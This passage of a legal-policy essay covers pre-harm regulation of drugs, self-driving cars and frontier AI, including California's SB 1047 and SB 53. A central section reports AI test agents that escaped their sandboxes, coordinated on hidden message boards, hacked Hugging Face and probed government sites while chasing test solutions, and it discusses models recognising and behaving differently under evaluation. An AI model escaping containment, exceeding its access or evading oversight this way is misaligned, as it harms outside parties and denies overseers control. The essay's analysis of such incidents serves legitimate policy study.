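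Critics object most strongly to prison sentences under the doctrine. In 2016 a federal appeal court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company whose products had given thousands of people salmonella. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and the government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew at the time that the eggs were contaminated. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that executives choose their jobs and that the DeCosters had reason to know their farms were dirty. These points justify punishing negligence, but not jailing someone who was careful. In 1948 the Senate voted for a stricter test, requiring wilfulness or gross negligence, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the change.

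### The costs of waiting for permission

The FDA's review system also harms patients who die while it is still reviewing an effective drug, though usually nobody can identify them. Approving a dangerous drug leads to grieving families and hearings in Congress, but few people notice when a good drug is delayed for a year, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

Some treatments never reach the agency. Trials are expensive, and a company will not pay for them if it expects to sell too little of the drug, perhaps because the disease is rare or the patent has expired.

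A third drawback is capture, which happens when a regulator begins to serve the industry it oversees. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and work to deadlines, and these fees now cover more than half the cost of reviewing human drugs. Critics worry that the agency now depends on the companies. A company pays the application fee even if the agency rejects its drug, which reduces the danger, but the agency negotiates the programme's terms with the industry before Congress renews it every five years. Large companies may also welcome requirements that small competitors cannot afford.

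The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the cost of delay in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) by studying what happened when the fees made reviews faster. They put the gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion, which equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. They also estimated that, even on extreme assumptions, drugs that companies submitted under the faster system and later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of about 56,000 life-years. Speeding up the reviews therefore seems to have done much more good than harm.

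Between $7 billion and $11 billion of the estimated gain was extra profit for the companies, so a large part of the "life-years" is money converted into years rather than longer lives. The calculation of harm leaves out side effects of drugs that stayed on the market. The estimate also compares fast approval with slow approval, so it doesn't measure what would happen if no approval were required and a company could again sell something like the elixir. It relies on averages over many drugs, from which a regulator can learn little about a product with a small chance of a single enormous accident.

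### 275 million miles without a death

Self-driving cars are a good test of how much a regulator can demand, because we know how dangerous human drivers are. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was lower:

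1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109 deaths per mile

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so showing that their death rate is below the human rate would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, and they would have been involved in about 96 deaths by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

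Ten years later, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has driven almost exactly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles were part of a public service, so the company collected much of the evidence after release.

They were not free of deaths, however. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after a second car struck him. The human figure of 1.09 includes deaths in which a driver was blameless, which is a reason to count these two as well. If both count, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles. Waymo has therefore not yet driven far enough to show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than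 average drivers, though that may well be true.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three crashes instead of 58, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury. These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

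Part of the reduction in injuries may come from Waymo cars driving with nobody inside to injure, whereas an ordinary car always has at least a driver. Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Empty cars can't explain the lower number of crashes in the independent study, so Waymo's cars do seem to crash less often.

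A system with a good average safety record can also be dangerous in particular conditions. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways and called its cars there an "imminent hazard". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that repeated incidents in construction zones prompted the decision, and that Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The regulator could restrict the service where the cars performed badly, while still allowing it on streets where they did well, without having to show that they were worse than human drivers overall.

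### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a permission system for cars that drive themselves without anyone watching the road. The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, may authorise a car only if it can travel "safely" and "legally", which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of traffic offences. An authorisation covers particular places and circumstances, so a car might be allowed on motorways but not in city centres. A company must take general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard after release.

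The minister must first publish safety principles, which Parliament has to approve. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

A careful and competent driver is harder to define. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that no clear definition emerged when the government asked for views. It proposes ten principles, most of which describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

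The paper rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials would be too small to produce enough data, and collision statistics would arrive only after the minister had made the decision. Britain's roads are also safer than America's, with roughly five deaths per billion vehicle miles. Showing that a car is merely as safe as the average British driver would take about 600 million miles without a death, more than twice the distance Waymo had driven by June.

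The government instead assumes that if each car drives carefully in tests, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. Driving examiners make the same assumption about people, which is reasonable because someone who copes with one roundabout will probably cope with the next. But software can fail in less familiar ways, as Waymo's trouble with construction zones suggests. Because the government relies on this assumption, the minister may authorise a car without proof that its death rate is below a limit. However, the Act lets the minister suspend an authorisation on suspicion that a car no longer meets the standard or has committed a traffic offence, even if nobody has been hurt.

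### The lie and the crash

A permission system depends on what the applicant tells the authority. Section 24 makes it an offence for a company to give the minister false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold safety-relevant information it has a duty to provide. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the car is likely to drive.

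Suppose a company discovers that its car often fails to see cyclists at dusk, and leaves this out of the test results it must submit. The company has committed the offence even if the minister refuses permission and the car never leaves the depot. If the minister grants permission and the car kills a cyclist at dusk, the company has also committed the aggravated offence in section 25. To prove the aggravated offence, the prosecutor must show that the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of that kind of incident. If the car instead kills a pedestrian at noon because its brakes fail, the company is guilty only of the original offence.

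| Offence | Must someone be hurt? | What the accused can prove in defence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving false safety information, or withholding it | No | That it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | 5 years |
| Destroying or altering safety information to keep the truth from the minister | No | No special defence, but the prosecutor must prove the intention | 5 years |
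| Either of these, followed by a death or serious injury of the kind concealed | Yes | That the offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk | 14 years |

The Act therefore punishes the misstatement itself and increases the penalty if harm follows. If two companies hide the same defect, which one faces the heavier charge depends on luck, as with the two drunk drivers, but here even the lucky company has committed a serious crime. Under American drug law, by contrast, the basic penalty for shipping an unapproved drug increases with dishonesty rather than injury.

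Companies cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulations may require a company to nominate someone responsible for its information. If the company commits an offence under section 24, that person commits it too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. This is harsher than *Park*, in which the prosecutor had the final burden of proof. The Act is more lenient towards other senior managers, who are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

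These offences cover dishonesty and carelessness about information, so they do not apply to a company that admits it cannot measure the risk. A company that truthfully tells the minister that nobody knows how often its car will kill someone has complied with section 24. The minister then has to decide whether to accept the uncertainty. A company could try to avoid having anything to disclose by not running the tests, but regulations under the Act can require companies to collect information as well as share it.

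### How much of the Act is in force

The authorisation system and the offences in sections 24 and 25 are in Part 1 of the Act, which has not come into force. The minister cannot authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. The consultation on the draft principles closed in September 2026, and the Department for Transport plans to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027.

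Most of Part 5 of the Act, which creates permits for driverless taxi and bus services, came into force on 15 May 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From January 2027, companies may not market a car to British customers as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. Like the rule about elixirs, this one governs the label, so a company can break it even if the car never crashes.

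Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September, under the older rules for private hire cars rather than the new permits (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The older rules require a licensed driver who is ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. At the time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

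A driverless service in London will also need the consent of Transport for London, the local transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urges the authority to examine the companies' safety claims carefully. The committee was not convinced that results from American cities would apply to London's complex road network.

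## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: an AI system that left its test

The rules on medicines and driverless cars mostly apply when a company offers its product to the public. In July 2026, during a test, an AI model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of the breach. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. Many copies of the models, called agents, worked on the tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses on its public products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

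### What happened and what it damaged

One internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI's account gives these dates:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 4 to 8 July: heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board.
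- 9 July: an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company.
- 10 to 12 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- 19 to 21 July: an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents, which had by then also taken over one of the company's own research clusters. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to them on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

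The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with login details for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the breach. There were no reports of injuries.

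Citing figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

No human directed the attack. The agents were trying to obtain solutions to the test, but the attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's scoring program did not check the extra condition they were trying to satisfy. One agent described the intrusion in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and some agents refused to take part.

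METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examined the models' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review. It covered roughly the week of the breach and left out the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which matters a great deal for the company's legal responsibility, therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word.

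### Incidents that came to light later

Fortune also describes agents that used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site, and the researchers who found it inferred that OpenAI staff had noticed and shut the agents down. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks before the company discussed it publicly.

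On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of the commission's login details and no changes to its data. Transluce, an AI research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple hack on a website belonging to the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site.

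By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had, like OpenAI, announced serious failures to contain agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

### Whether tests can verify these models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected.

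In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better.

Recognising a test matters if it changes what a model does. In 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train the o3 model not to hide or distort relevant information. In their tests, the rate of this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made the behaviour rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

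In the Hugging Face breach, the models behaved worse in the test than they probably would have in a product. After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

A compromise rate a hundred times lower in the product than in testing may still be too high. Suppose that one run in a hundred compromises infrastructure in testing, and one in 10,000 does so in the product. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the product's rate was no higher than one in 10,000. At that rate, a million such runs a day would cause a hundred compromises a day. Few customers set hacking tasks this hard, so the real number would be lower, but nobody can calculate it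 without knowing what customers will ask for.

The breach also undermines the rule of three's assumption that tests include dangerous situations in realistic proportions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A tester who left those tasks out, perhaps because they reveal little about a model's skill, would have missed most of the danger.

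The other assumption is that the trials are independent. The agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could change the behaviour of hundreds of others. A thousand clean runs by isolated agents are weak evidence of how a thousand agents will behave when they can communicate, which OpenAI had not expected these agents to do.

Like the models, the sandbox could not be fully verified. OpenAI had tested and validated it, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. A developer that relies on containment because it cannot verify a model needs evidence that the containment will hold against that model.

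### Internal use and the meaning of deployment

OpenAI says the model behind most of the breach was a research prototype for internal use only. If a statute defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders, OpenAI never deployed it, so any duty that begins at release would not have applied, even though the model had already damaged an outside company.

A wider definition of deployment includes putting a system to use. OpenAI deployed the agents in this sense, because it gave them tasks, computing power and many days to work. Hugging Face's servers were in the same danger whether a customer or OpenAI's own test team was running the agents.

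OpenAI's hundredfold comparison makes the narrow definition look worse. The company keeps its strongest safeguards for products and may remove them for internal tests, so a law that covers only release does not apply to the model when it is more dangerous.

Developers have a reasonable objection to the wide definition. If a test counts as deployment, and a developer must show that a model is safe before deploying it, the developer can never run the tests that would provide the evidence. Drug law avoids this by permitting supervised trials of unapproved medicines. A similar rule for AI could require containment and monitoring during a test without requiring proof that the model is safe. A developer who ran a test without monitoring would break the rule, even if no agent left the sandbox.

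### Who could be responsible under existing law

An opinion piece on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. Lieu is a California Democrat. The best-known offences under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. One of them covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", but only if the access itself was intentional, so being reckless about whether a break-in will happen is not enough.

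Companies normally commit crimes through their employees, and no OpenAI employee is known to have intended to access Hugging Face's computers. The agents' written reasoning might be strong evidence of guilt if a person had written it, but a program cannot be a defendant, and no established rule treats a program's reasoning as its owner's intention. Some American courts have combined what different employees knew. That would help a prosecutor connect the team that saw the warning signs in May with the managers who resumed the tests in July, but it would not show that anyone intended a break-in.

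Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Whatever the intent, a charge of reckless endangerment would fail because the known facts suggest no danger of death or serious injury.

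A negligence claim looks more promising because it does not require intent. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many training runs but not on this test. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The July version might not have done so, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the breach using what it had learned. OpenAI could also reply that it removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, but that reason is weaker for a monitor, which can watch an agent without limiting its abilities.

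Hugging Face would also have to prove damage. Unlike the people in *TransUnion* whose files never left the company, it suffered an intrusion and presumably had to pay for investigation and repairs. But American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss. The 1986 Act lets victims of hacking sue, but not for negligent design of software.

The facts resemble *Rylands v Fletcher* more closely than most AI accidents do. OpenAI kept something dangerous on its own premises for its own purposes, and it escaped and harmed someone else. Liability for an abnormally dangerous activity does not depend on releasing a product, so it would not be a defence that the test was internal. However, the American version of the rule covers physical harm, and stolen data and repair bills probably do not qualify. Ordinary product liability, by contrast, generally applies only to those who sell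 or distribute a product, and OpenAI did neither with the research model.

Other companies might share the blame. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, attributes "significant security errors" to both OpenAI and the third-party software it relied on. If the software's supplier was careless, OpenAI might recover some of its losses from the supplier. Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and if the company should have found them, a court could reduce the damages it is awarded. But a flaw nobody knew about is poor evidence that either the supplier or Hugging Face was careless.

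Public authorities have more room to act. In August, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. They also warned that OpenAI's inability to control its products "may pose an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm", wording that resembles the test for an injunction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can treat a practice as unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, so it does not have to wait for an accident. It would still have to show that likelihood, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this rule.

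### Paul Ohm's evidence to the Senate

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had already called OpenAI's test and its response "reckless" in a letter, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that the FTC's powers and state tort law could already hold AI companies to account. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his view that common law is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new situations. He also saw a place for criminal law, but said the hacking statutes' intent requirement, which legislators wrote with human offenders in mind, could limit their use.

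LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue AI developers and deployers under the 1986 Act when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with such an attack. Strict liability would help patients if an agent shut down a hospital, but it would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was injured. Hugging Face would have needed the proposed right to sue under the 1986 Act.

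Both proposals respond to harm, so even strict liability would give the Education Department nothing for an attempted hack that had no effect. Strict liability might still influence developers before any harm occurs, as Shavell's theory predicts. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the same case for liability and describes lawsuits as one of the main routes to compensation while federal legislation moves slowly.

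Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the subcommittee that models increasingly recognise safety tests and may conceal their aims from testers. He wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development. With it, they might see warnings like those of late May before a model reached anyone else's computers.

Several Republican senators worried more about falling behind China. Their concern is a stronger argument against a rule that stops research than against one that requires monitoring, though security measures can also slow research. OpenAI says the measures it took in response to the breach delayed its frontier research, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

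### Three bills after the breach

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Large developers would have to build in the means to slow, suspend or stop their most powerful models. A developer without a working switch could therefore be breaking the law even if no emergency occurred.

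A switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, once its staff understood what was happening, but the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems more than a week earlier. The bill would also require companies to report certain incidents and, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, to preserve records for investigators.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the reporting duty covers only a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, and loss of control over a model. These events must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The July breach might count as loss of control, but it began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. The department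 could answer that the test ended when the agents entered someone else's servers. The sponsors had reason to exempt tests, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them and reporting all of it would bury the serious cases. The draft dates from 13 July, before either company had disclosed the breach, so the sponsors did not have this case in mind. They could narrow the exemption by requiring a report whenever a test affects an outsider.

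The Stop Rogue AI Act takes a milder approach. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards for using AI agents securely, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). These would cover checking what agents do, evaluating their reliability, keeping tamper-proof logs and maintaining an inventory of agents. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) says the aim is to let businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents inside their own networks. The standards would therefore be relevant to internal use. Even if they were voluntary, a victim could cite them in a negligence case as evidence of what a careful company does.

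Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of the hearing. The bill would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley described it as liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. Because the bill covers operators, it could reach a company that runs its own agents internally, as OpenAI did.

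*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarises a version of the bill that would amend the 1986 Act. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking, though the summary can also be read as requiring the operator to know that the damage will follow. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This is a negligence standard, lower than Hawley's phrase "reckless design" suggests. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, so a case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

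Recklessness therefore seems to be enough for an operator to be liable once a hack has caused damage or loss. It is unclear from published accounts of the bill whether recklessness is enough when no hack succeeds. Prosecutors could charge attempts and conspiracies without a completed hack, but American criminal law normally requires an attempt to be intentional. If a company recklessly released a thousand agents and their only attack failed, as the one on the Education Department's website did, the company would not have attempted a hack in that sense. Unless the final text creates a separate offence of reckless deployment, the bill would probably spare that company but would punish an equally reckless one whose agents succeeded.

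## California, New York and the European Union: penalties before any harm

Hawley and Murphy's bill would mainly affect companies whose agents succeed in hacking someone. Two years earlier, California's legislature had debated SB 1047, a bill to penalise companies for releasing a dangerous AI model that had not yet hurt anyone. The bill failed. Later laws in California and New York kept many of its duties but not its central ban.

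### The release ban in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, and some modified versions of them. Its list of "critical harms" included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

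The June 2024 version of the California bill banned commercial or public use of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable a critical harm" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The state attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The committee mentioned no requirement of harm for these penalties, but it did mention a requirement of harm or imminent danger for injunctions, damages and shutdown orders.

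The committee denied that the bill created a state licensing regime, and no official would have had to approve a release. But from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before releasing a model.

Developers also had to write a safety plan before training began, with tests that would provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but the developer of an unverifiable model might still have been unable to comply. An early draft by the California Legislature seems to have been stricter. To qualify for an exemption from some duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability.

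### Anthropic's argument against pre-harm enforcement

In July 2024 the AI company Anthropic (2024) wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill only if lawmakers amended it. Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning the state's power to penalise or stop a developer before any harm occurs. Anthropic agreed that AI might soon be capable of causing catastrophes and that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent them. But it thought pre-harm enforcement suited mature industries, where people already know which precautions work. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that state officials with no experience of building such models might demand expensive and useless precautions.

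Anthropic proposed that each company publish a safety plan and decide what to put in it. If the plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic expected this to appeal even to sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril".

But other people would share that peril, and Anthropic did not propose compulsory insurance for catastrophes that cost more than the developer could pay. Its stronger argument was that companies know more than officials. Shavell also gives this as one reason to prefer liability, though it is a weaker reason when a system cannot be verified.

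Anthropic accepted some penalties where no harm had occurred. It would have let the state act against a company that had no plan, did not follow its plan or lied about it, and against imminent catastrophic risks. But it opposed letting the state decide, before an accident, whether a plan was good enough.

### The August amendments

Lawmakers accepted many of these changes in August. The table compares the June version with the final text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

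| | June 2024 | As passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm" | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm" |
| Uses under the ban | Commercial or public | Any, except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
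| Outside check | Auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |
| Financial penalties on developers for breaking safety duties | No condition of harm mentioned | Only after harm, or for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or for an imminent risk | Available without either |

The change from "can" to "will" favoured developers, because a model that is able to help someone build a weapon may be unlikely to do so if the company restricts who can use it. The change from assurance to care mattered more for unverifiable models, because their developers can take care even though they cannot give assurance.

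But the ban survived, and it did not require fault. A careful developer would still have broken it by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If nobody was hurt and no danger was imminent, the developer would have paid no penalty, but a court could have ordered it to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of an order to fix an egregious vulnerability before continuing to sell the model. Such an order could cost a company with a popular product more than a fine would.

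In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) accepted that the bill now allowed much less enforcement before harm, but called the remaining power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". It also worried about the auditing rules. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the amendments abolished a proposed state division for frontier models but let another agency set binding requirements for auditors. Even so, Fortune (2024) reports that Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms.

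The attorney general would still have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable. The bill set no numerical limit, so a court might have weighed the size of a possible catastrophe against its uncertain likelihood, as the Colorado Supreme Court did with Hall's skiing. Proving that an unmeasured risk was imminent would have been harder.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

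He accepted the idea of acting before harm, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and argued that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting.

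Cost is a crude measure of danger, but it is easy to check. A rule based on danger would require someone to assess each model first, which is difficult when the model cannot be verified.

### What SB 53 punishes

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. In July 2025 Wiener used the report to expand another bill, SB 53 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

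SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. The bill defined such risks by a threshold of about 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and its main duties applied to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer:

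- fails to publish a required document;
- breaks its own framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk.

None of these violations requires proof that the model was dangerous or that the company's conduct hurt anyone, although the definition of a reportable incident often includes an injury. The law contains most of what Anthropic was willing to accept in July 2024, but it omits the ban SB 1047 had kept on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

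Late changes weakened the bill further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Lawmakers also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

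SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 would have, which mattered after the Hugging Face breach. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request.

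In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

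### New York removes its ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. It applied whether or not the harm occurred, which made the act stricter in this respect than the final SB 1047.

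Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and replaced most of the text with duties modelled on SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid false statements. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million.

These duties take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress first overrides state AI laws, as some federal bills would. New York therefore never enforced its ban on dangerous deployment, and as of December 2026 no RAISE Act duties are in force there.

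### The European Union's AI Act

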